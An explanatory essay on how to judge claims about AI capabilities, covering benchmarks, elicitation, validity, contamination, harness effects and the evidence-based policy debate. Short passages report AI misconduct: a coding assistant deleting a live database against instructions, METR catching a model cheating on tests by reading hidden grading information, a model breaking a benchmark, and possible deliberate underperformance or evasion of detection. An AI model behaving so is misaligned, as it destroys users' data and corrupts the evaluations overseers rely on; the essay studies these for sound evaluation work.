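# How to judge claims about what AI can do, and whether demanding evidence understates long-run risks

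## What a capability claim says, and why the standard of evidence is disputed

A capability claim says that an AI system can or cannot do a specified kind of task under specified conditions. A company makes one when it announces that its new model repairs software faults. A government laboratory makes one when it reports that a model would be of little help to an attacker, and so does a critic who insists that no chatbot can plan. Most such claims concern general-purpose models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, code and images and can be used for many different tasks. Engineers do not write a model's abilities into it one by one, so people have to test it to find out what it can do.

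*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that people use test scores well beyond research. Companies rely on them when they release and advertise models, buyers when they write procurement guidelines, and officials when they debate policy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts for the world's governments, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". It is easy to leave out those conditions, but a claim without them can mean several quite different things, so two people who disagree about it may be discussing different claims.

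### How a test fits together

Suppose a website's login page has a bug that lets in anyone who leaves the password box empty. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a bug like this as a worked example. The example is convenient because most people can tell whether such a bug is still there.

To find out whether an AI system can repair a bug in a website, an evaluator gives a model the bug report and a copy of the site's code. On its own, a model only turns input into output, usually text, and cannot open a file. The evaluator therefore runs it inside a harness, software that supplies prompts, tools, and memory and sets limits on time and spending. A model that a harness equips to act over many steps is called an agent. As Anthropic notes, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. Better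 tools may raise the score even if the model has not changed.

The next step is to check whether the attempt succeeded. For the login page, one program can submit an empty password and check that the site refuses it, while a second AI model judges the quality of the new code against written criteria. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for bug fixing, consists of 500 issues from 12 open-source software projects. A repair passes if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the others. A score of 60% means that 60% of the repairs passed under that rule and in that harness. Whether the score supports any broader claim about programming skill is a question of what researchers call construct validity.

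Two evaluators can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores because one put more effort into getting the model's best performance. This effort is called elicitation. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, gives examples in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and picking the best, or having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times as much training computation would have.

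Deployment data are records of how AI systems are used and how they perform in ordinary work, such as how many AI-written repairs a firm's programmers accepted last month and how many they later had to undo. Because these records exist only once people are using a system, they cannot warn of problems before release, but they are strong evidence of how it performs in practice. Weidinger and colleagues compare them with reports of drug side effects. Trials before approval catch many side effects, but some appear only when a large and varied population takes the medicine. Such reports helped to reveal that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause heart inflammation in young men.

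### Five claims about one bug

With these parts in hand, the sentence "AI can fix bugs" comes apart into at least five claims.

| Claim | Applied to the login bug | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It did the task once | The agent repaired this bug on one occasion | A record of the attempt and a check that the repair works |
| It can do the task when pushed | With good tools, good prompts and enough tries, the agent repairs bugs of this kind | Success under strong elicitation, with the effort and cost stated |
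| It does the task reliably | The agent repairs such bugs nearly every time, however the user words the report | Repeated trials of the same tasks under varied conditions |
| It is useful at the task in a job | A software team does better work, or more of it, by handing over such bugs | The verdict of people who must live with the repairs, or deployment data |
| It cannot do the task | No reasonable effort gets a working repair out of the agent | Failure despite strong elicitation, on tasks that someone has shown to be solvable |

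A single success proves that a task is possible. That is enough for some purposes. A mathematician, for example, needs to find a proof only once. But the success may have followed a hundred unreported failures, and an agent that can do something when pushed may be far from doing it reliably. Let *p* be the chance that an agent repairs the bug on any one try, and suppose that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. In Anthropic's example, *p* is 75%. Over three tries, the agent has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 42% chance of succeeding every time. Over ten tries, those chances are almost 100% and roughly 6%. Both figures are accurate for the same agent, so an advertiser and a detractor could quote different ones without lying.

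*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model ran five times on every task of two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. The paper measured consistency on each task by taking the success rate *p* and computing (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time would score only 0.25. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new models while accuracy climbed. A high consistency score doesn't show that an agent is competent, since one that always fails also scores 1, and the study covers only two benchmarks with one harness each. Still, its results are enough to show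 that a rising success rate doesn't by itself make an agent a dependable worker.

Usefulness depends on more than reliability. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a good assistant for a programmer who checks its work, yet be unacceptable if it acts alone. An agent may also pass the tests every time and still produce code that no team wants. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the American evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written repairs, most of which had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each repair. They accepted only 68% of the human-written repairs that their projects had in fact adopted. After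 adjusting for this strictness, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the fault.

METR says explicitly that this does not show the models to be incapable. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human colleague would have, and METR thinks better prompting would probably remove many of the defects. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. The study undermines the inference from "passes the tests" to "does the job as it stands", but not the claim that a model could do the job with more attempts, feedback or better prompting.

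A claim that a model lacks an ability, or negative claim, needs the strongest evidence because it covers attempts that nobody has made. The evaluator may have stopped too soon. When the AI Security Institute let agents use much more computation on each task, it found that tests with a fixed computation budget can underestimate agents, especially newer models. Success rates rose by up to 25 percent, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. The task may also be faulty. When a leading model fails all of a hundred trials of a task, Anthropic advises suspecting a broken task before an incapable agent.

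### Two errors and who pays for them

There are two ways to get a capability claim wrong. One can believe a false claim of ability, or dismiss a true one.

A false claim about what an AI can do often harms people other than those who believed it. A firm that trusts an agent with its login page and does not check the result leaves its customers' accounts exposed. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions, and that a chatbot run by New York City gave businesses illegal advice. In such cases, the first people harmed are the owner of the data or the shopkeeper who follows the advice. If a government wrongly believes that a harmless product has a dangerous ability, it may restrict the product, which hurts developers and everyone who would have benefited from it.

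An employer who dismisses a real AI ability can lose some productivity, but the loss is mild and the employer can correct the mistake next year. The mistake is more serious when the ability can do harm. An agent that can find the login bug to repair it can very likely find it for an attacker too, and site owners who had heard that AI was bad at this will have left their sites unprotected, even though they had no part in the assessment. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers had not established that the models had this ability, but they chose to risk taking an unnecessary precaution rather than risk missing a danger.

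A flawed test can lead people to accept a false claim or reject a true one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had recommended, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tasks had tests so strict that they rejected working repairs, and others had tests so loose that they accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Fixing the tests would reduce both kinds of error, but demanding a higher score would not. If the evidence stays the same, a stricter standard means accepting fewer false claims but rejecting more true ones. The choice of standard therefore depends on which mistake people would rather make, and people with different things at stake disagree about that.

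### Why the standard is fought over

Companies build the models, run many of the tests and hold most of the deployment data. They gain when customers believe a model is capable and when regulators believe it is safe. Outside evaluators such as METR and the AI Security Institute worry about both overstating and understating what models can do. Some researchers, many of them at universities, want stronger evidence before anyone believes a claim. Weidinger and colleagues, for example, want monitoring after release and tests that track real-world performance.

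People who hold the long-run risk view think decisions made now should give heavy weight to catastrophic or irreversible harm from later, more capable AI. Nobody has yet observed such harm, but they argue that by the time anyone does, it may be too late to act. This view conflicts with an evidence-first standard, under which a claim, or a rule based on it, should wait until observed evidence supports it.

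These positions do not divide researchers into clear camps. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues and also signed the best-known academic call for evidence-based AI policy. Rishi Bommasani, the call's lead author, served in the international report's writing group with Stephen Casper, one of the call's sharpest critics.

They are at odds because a demand for evidence has opposite effects depending on who has to meet it. If a company claims that its agent repairs login bugs as well as a professional, the company must provide the evidence, and without good evidence the claim fails. If a legislature proposes that developers must guard against catastrophic misuse, the legislature must provide the evidence, and without good evidence the rule is delayed while the companies carry on as before. Lawyers use the term "burden of proof" for the question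 of which side must supply evidence and who loses if neither can. A sceptic who applies one standard to every claim will therefore hinder the industry in some cases and help it in others.

The phrase "evidence-based AI policy" became a slogan in the United States in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most advanced models adopt and follow safety plans. Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from such models, and Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill that September, called for rules grounded in "empirical evidence and science". In the same month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a "high evidentiary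 standard".

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed at the time that many people who used the phrase were also critics of the bill, and suspected that some of them wanted no regulation at all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objected that too high a standard of evidence is self-defeating, because it can block rules that make companies disclose what they know, and such rules are one way to get the missing evidence. The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and colleagues had also asked for more transparency, reports of harmful incidents and an early-warning system, and they expected much more powerful and risky models "in the near future". Even Newsom, as Transformer noted, had said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

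The term "evidence-based" has also been used in more than one sense. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts prediction and analysis as evidence alongside observed harms, so much of what people concerned about long-run risks rely on would qualify. A month later, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) announced an article in the journal *Science* in which 20 scholars used the same term. Hardly anyone in the debate now opposes evidence as such, but people disagree about whether a forecast counts as evidence and how much evidence a rule needs when the harm it addresses has never happened.

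## Checking that a test measures what is claimed

People who have to support a capability claim usually offer a test score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to tell which claims a given score supports. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by four of the same researchers, reduces this method to three questions: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the result supports the claim.

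People often treat the first two questions as one. The brief mentions OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on graduate exams, and Anthropic's claim that Claude had "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". Anyone can check a claim about exam performance by giving the model the exam, but a claim about reasoning can't be checked as directly, because people have to infer reasoning from what a model does.

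Salaudeen and colleagues call a directly observable performance a criterion, and an ability inferred from such performances a construct. The share of problems in a particular linear algebra textbook that a model gets right is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was tested. Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The claim that it would also do well on the textbook goes only a little further, and a sceptic could settle it by testing the model on the textbook problems. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert goes much further, since human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

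Psychologists have had this problem with human tests for decades, and the framework borrows five kinds of support from them:

- Content validity: the questions cover everything the claim is about.
- External validity: the result holds in other settings and with other question formats.
- Criterion validity: the score predicts, or at least agrees with, some result that people already trust, such as marks in a real examination.
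- Construct validity: the parts of the test fit together as the parts of the ability should, the scores agree with other tests of the same ability, and they do not merely duplicate tests of a different one.
- Consequential validity: decisions that people base on the score turn out as they intended.

Every claim needs the first two. A claim about a performance other than the one tested also needs criterion validity, and a claim about a construct needs all five. (Many researchers use "construct validity" more broadly, to cover all five.)

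### From GPQA to "reasons like a scientist"

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks*, a page that tracks test scores, reports that specialists score about 65% in their own field and experts from other fields score 34%. On GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset of 198 questions, the best model had reached 95.45% by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

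Models beat scientists on this test, but whether they reason like scientists is a separate question. The table lists increasingly ambitious claims, with assessments based on Salaudeen and colleagues' discussion of the evidence in the original GPQA paper.

| Claim about a high-scoring model | What the claim needs | What GPQA provides |
|---|---|---|
| It answers GPQA questions correctly | A properly run test | The score itself |
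| It answers other graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three subjects | Good coverage of the subjects and similar results on similar tests | Fairly good support: experts wrote the questions and non-specialists do badly, though some topics may be missing |
| It answers graduate-level science questions in general | Scores that track results in real examinations | Some support: human experts' scores are a yardstick, but the paper made no comparison with real examinations |
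| It diagnoses patients accurately | Proof that science scores predict correct diagnoses | Almost none |
| It reasons like a scientist | All five kinds of support | Very little |

The last claim fails for several reasons. GPQA supplies the question and lists the right answer among the options, whereas a working scientist has to find a question worth asking and a way to answer it. The test therefore leaves out much of what the claim covers. Its creators also did not compare GPQA scores with other assessments of reasoning, such as an interview with an expert.

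It is also unclear how much the test measures reasoning and how much it measures knowledge. To check this, GPQA tested non-specialists who could use Google, and their poor results suggest that looking things up is not enough. But their time was limited, and a model that learned much of the scientific literature in training may recall what they did not find.

A score of 95% would be good evidence of a human candidate's scientific ability, because people who can answer such questions have usually picked up other scientific skills too. We can't assume the same of a model. The score supports the second claim in the table fairly well, which is enough for someone who wants help with textbook-style science questions. A laboratory that replaced researchers because of the score would be relying on the fifth claim.

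Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked at whether tests of reasoning measure something different from tests of knowledge. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or too sensitive to formatting, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning, their rankings should agree more closely with one another than with those of knowledge benchmarks, but often they didn't. In one analysis, having the same answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as having the same subject.

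Models' rankings on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, turned out to resemble their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or just because it reasons badly.

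These results do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model. Models that are good at one task tend to be good at many, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for this before comparing the rankings, so two distinct abilities that improve together would look like one. Still, a high rank on a reasoning benchmark is not enough, without further evidence, to show reasoning as opposed to knowledge.

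### What 445 benchmark papers did

The GPQA paper at least compared its questions with human performance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that most papers do less. The team searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". That left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out papers that were off the subject. Then 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept those that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

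One expert then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims. A second expert did the same for 46 papers. The two agreed only moderately (an average of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the percentages are best read as approximate.

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12%, all the questions came from easily available datasets, and in another 27% some of them did. Reusing questions can subtly skew a test. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that borrows its questions reveals little about how well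 a model handles awkward numbers. Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Bean and colleagues turned these findings into an eight-part checklist and tried it on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems in words.

| Checklist | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability and its parts | Clear definition, but no separate measure of reading comprehension and logic |
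| Measure that ability and nothing else | Slips in arithmetic can lower the score; the creators gave their own model a calculator but did not make it part of the test |
| Choose representative questions | Varied questions, but no rewordings to see whether phrasing matters |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused material | Not an issue, since all the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret reserve of questions; models do markedly worse on fresh ones of the same kind |
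| Use statistics to compare models | Several runs, with the spread of results |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify the test as a measure of the ability | A comparison with other sets of maths problems, but no account of how such problems relate to logical reasoning |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that it is a mistake to treat success on its math problems as evidence of "logical reasoning" in general. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference. It also could count only what papers reported, so a test may be better than its paper suggests.

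### Two accounts of validity

The checklist requires a justification but doesn't specify what form it should take. Philosophers of measurement disagree about this, and in 2026 the disagreement extended to AI testing. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) defends the use of nomological networks, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. A nomological network is a map of how an ability relates to other abilities and to observable tasks. On this view, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place on the map, and a test of reasoning is valid if its scores correlate with other scores as the map predicts.

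Freiesleben suggests that researchers first draw the map, starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, a standard theory in psychology. They then write a benchmark for each simple task on it, such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism, and combine the results into a weighted score for reasoning. Next they check whether the scores correlate as predicted. For example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores but be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the predictions fail, either the tests or the map must change, and researchers can't tell which from the data. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, since benchmark design is immature.

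Freiesleben prefers this approach to two rivals. One, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, requires that the ability really exist inside the test-taker and cause the score. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because research into their inner workings has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. The other treats validity as a property of the argument that leads from a score to its interpretation and use. Freiesleben objects that this account offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

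Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, replies that he uses the argument-based account for a different purpose. Even if a perfect map showed that a model reasons well, it would not show that a product built on the model works, or that the people who check its output catch its mistakes. Each of those is a further inference, and inferences that are sound individually may not form a sound chain.

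Reynolds illustrates this with a law firm. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. Both figures could be right even if a fifth of the finished memos omit a crucial case, because neither study measured omissions. In a similar real case, companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented material because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues later found that two of these tools gave answers containing invented material to more than 17% of queries.

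A chain can also break when its links do meet. Let *B* be a model's benchmark score, *D* whether its draft is defective and *Z* whether the memo is still defective after review. The chance of a bad memo is then

P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D*, *B*) × P(*D* | *B*), summed over the possible values of *D*.

A study of reviewers usually estimates P(*Z* | *D*), the chance that a defect survives review, averaged over all models. That average is the right quantity only if reviewers catch the same share of every model's defects. Suppose a high-scoring model makes 10 defective drafts in 100 and a low-scoring one makes 30. The high-scoring model's errors are subtle, so reviewers catch 5 of its 10 defective drafts, but they catch 27 of the other model's 30. Applying the overall catch rate of 80% to both models would suggest that 2 defective drafts from the high-scoring model and 6 from the low-scoring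 one survive review. The actual numbers are 5 and 3, so the average ranks the two models in the wrong order.

Freiesleben accepts that the two accounts can complement each other, and had himself adopted the argument-based one a few months earlier in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), written with Sebastian Zezulka. Which account is better depends on the claim. Assessing "it reasons like a scientist" requires a network that sets out what scientific reasoning consists of and how it relates to other abilities. Reynolds points out that a firm can check "it will draft reliable memos for this firm" more directly, by testing the finished memos on a sample of its own cases and leaving open whether the model reasons at all.

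### Estimating abilities from many tests

Freiesleben proposes drawing the map first and then testing it. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025), who also worked on the 445-paper review, starts from the scores instead. Kearns took the results of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard and looked for a smaller number of abilities that could account for them.

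The usual statistical tool for this is factor analysis, which psychologists use on human test results. It treats the table of scores *B* as

*B* = *LF* + *E*,

where *F* holds each model's level of each hidden ability, *L* how much each test draws on each ability, and *E* the errors peculiar to single tests, such as a confusing answer format. Applied to the puzzle scores, this method found one dominant ability that explained 72% of the variation the tests had in common. Earlier researchers had taken a similar result as a sign of general intelligence in models. Kearns suspected that it largely reflected size, since models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) tend to do better at everything.

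His structured capabilities model therefore lets each ability depend on the logarithm of an AI model's size, plus a part that size doesn't explain. It also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, flat near the level of guessing and near 100%. It yielded three main abilities, which Kearns interprets as simple counting and parsing, common-sense understanding of language, and keeping track of many steps. Including size improved the model on two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity.

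The evidence for the model is weaker than the thesis suggests. Kearns found much the same three abilities when he kept the S-shaped curve and left size out, so the curve probably did more than the size term to break up the dominant factor. When he hid one set of puzzles at a time and predicted the highest scores on it, his model's average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the main existing method, but chance could easily have produced the difference. All the puzzles were multiple-choice and came from one benchmark. Kearns has shown how researchers might estimate abilities without relying on any single test, though the three he found may not appear in other data.

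He also rejects Freiesleben's starting point. He thinks human theories such as Cattell–Horn–Carroll do not fully apply to models because models, unlike people, get predictably better with size and can train on a test's answers. Freiesleben expects the theory of models' abilities to diverge eventually from the human one, but wants to begin with human abilities because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever researchers intend.

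### Ranking models with a flawed test

Someone who only needs to choose between two models may not care what a test measures, as long as the better model scores higher. Salaudeen and colleagues accept much of this. If Olympiad scores reliably predict marks in college algebra, people can use them for that purpose without knowing what ability the Olympiad measures.

There is evidence that quite imperfect tests can still rank models roughly correctly. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of how well models forecast the effects of changes in companies, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, and the benchmark picked the better forecaster in 89% of pairs. With so few models, however, the correlation is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.92. The benchmark's second-place model came fifth on real changes, in a group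 with almost identical scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted scores on tests that it treated as missing. The predictions put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time if their true scores were at least five points apart, and did worse when near ties were included.

The top-scoring models, which get most of the advertising, are often nearly tied. The first and third models on GPQA Diamond are 0.75 points apart, or one or two of its 198 questions. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) found that pooling results from several tests helps with close comparisons, but that people still need tests that can separate the leading models when scores are close to the maximum.

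Even a correct ranking shows only how models compare with each other. *EvalBuilder* (2026) points out that a benchmark can keep models in the right order while shifting or compressing all their scores. That matters little when a hospital is choosing between two diagnostic models, but to decide whether to use either on patients, the hospital needs to know how often each one is wrong.

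## Checking that a score is sound

A hospital that wants to know how often a diagnostic model is wrong needs a test of the right ability and a score it can trust. Suppose it gives two models the same 200 questions about patients, and model A gets 85% right while model B gets 82%. Model A may be better, but it may also have seen some of the answers in training, used shortcuts to answer the questions, run in better software or been lucky. The answer key may also contain errors. Testers can check for each of these possibilities, and some of the checks take very little effort.

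### Contamination

Developers train language models on text from much of the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available, so a model's training data may include test questions or answers. This is called contamination. Suppose that model A had memorised 40 of the 200 answers. Without those questions, its score is 130 out of 160, or 81%, and it no longer leads model B. The risk is highest for old questions because they have had the most time to spread, and Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks reuse material from earlier ones.

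The most direct check is an overlap search, in which a program searches the training data for long runs of words from each test question. The tester compares the model's score on the questions that turned up with its score on the rest. A much higher score on the matched questions suggests that the model memorized them, although they may simply be easier. If a second model with different training data scores equally well on both groups, a difference in difficulty becomes a less likely explanation. An overlap search misses questions that someone has reworded or translated, and usually only the developer can run one, since few companies let outsiders see their training data.

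Outsiders can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops, as it does for many models on the school arithmetic of GSM8K. However, it is difficult to make the new questions exactly as hard as the old ones. The research group Epoch AI faced this problem with Slay the Spire, a nearly decade-old strategy video game that models have a lot of information about. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the group also had models play the sequel, which launched in 2026. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the old game and 35% in the new one.

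The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so Astra's higher win rate there proves little by itself. The best human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel. Astra won about a fifth as often as they did in the original, which it knew well, and more than a third as often in the sequel, which it knew less about. If its success came mostly from memory, we would expect it to have come closer to the best players' win rate in the original.

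A third method is to keep the test questions secret. But testing a commercial model over the internet sends the questions through the developer's computers, so each test makes them less secret. Organisers can avoid this by accepting only programs that run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all the winning entries in that year's contest, run by ARC Prize, an organisation that makes reasoning tests for AI, could run offline. Requiring this excludes most of the leading commercial models, because their owners do not hand them over. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions.

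### Cheating on the test

A model that has never seen a question can still get credit for it without doing the task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In some attempts, for example, the model accessed hidden information about how the test would check its work. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness.

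METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts. The table gives each estimate with its 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of cases.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
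|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Each treatment involves a guess about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the attempts as failures means assuming that it would have failed. Leaving them out means assuming that the remaining attempts are typical, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high time horizon. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research.

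Counting cheating as failure seems right when the claim is that the model does what its user asks, since a customer who ordered a working program did not get one. But a cheating attempt is poor evidence either way about what the model could do. Cheating may take considerable skill, though usually not the skill being tested, so the tester should close the loophole and run the task again.

Even the lowest figure may be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to notice still counts as success. Testers look for cheating by reading records of attempts, especially surprising successes, and OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful testers may find different rates. A lower cheating rate in a later model might mean that the model had become more honest or that it had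 learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The problem also occurs outside METR's tasks. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra found "a creative way to break" a board game benchmark that Epoch AI had built. A model might also underperform on purpose, which matters most when someone claims that it lacks a dangerous ability.

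### Harness and budget

The best-documented case of a harness changing a score is from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's results table. That run used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard harness the model scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

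The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard harness carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. For the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs at several levels of reasoning effort, which is how much the model is set to reason before it acts.

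| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, about $26,000 | 98.6%, about $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, about $37,000 | 98.4%, about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8%, about $41,000 | 99.9%, about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6%, about $48,000 | 98.4%, about $19,000 |

In the standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% there even with reasoning effort set to none. Spending more did not mean scoring higher either. Lower-effort runs cost more because the model needed more actions to finish a game. A score therefore needs both the effort setting and the cost reported with it.

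OpenAI had come across the effect in July, when its researchers were puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how they switched on one setting that retains the model's reasoning and another that condenses long conversations. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The earlier result therefore did not prove that the model could not play such games.

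Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are correct, but they support different claims. The 100% shows what the model can do when well equipped. The 70.3% is more useful for comparing it with other companies' models, because they can all run in the same harness, although a common harness may suit some models better than others. The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. ARC Prize's results table has Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, just below GPT-6.2 Astra, but Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, score almost the same, while the standard harness shows a gain from 62.7% to 70.3%.

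It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model in September, advertised the 99.9%. News outlets compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits that it did so too. But the 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far better on that harness, but its lead was 55 points instead of 92.

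Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a larger effect. It gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 99.95% with Strands, an open-source harness, compared with a listed score of 30.16% otherwise. The developers were testing their own software, so the result needs an independent repeat, but the size of the effect is in line with what ARC Prize found for Astra.

Tests that only ask questions are less sensitive to the setup, but it can still change their scores. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which one model's score on GPQA Diamond, the science test, varied between 74% and 80%. Popular testing programs word the prompts differently and use different values for temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A strict answer format can affect scores more. Epoch AI notes that some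 models score below random guessing because they do not write their answer in the required form.

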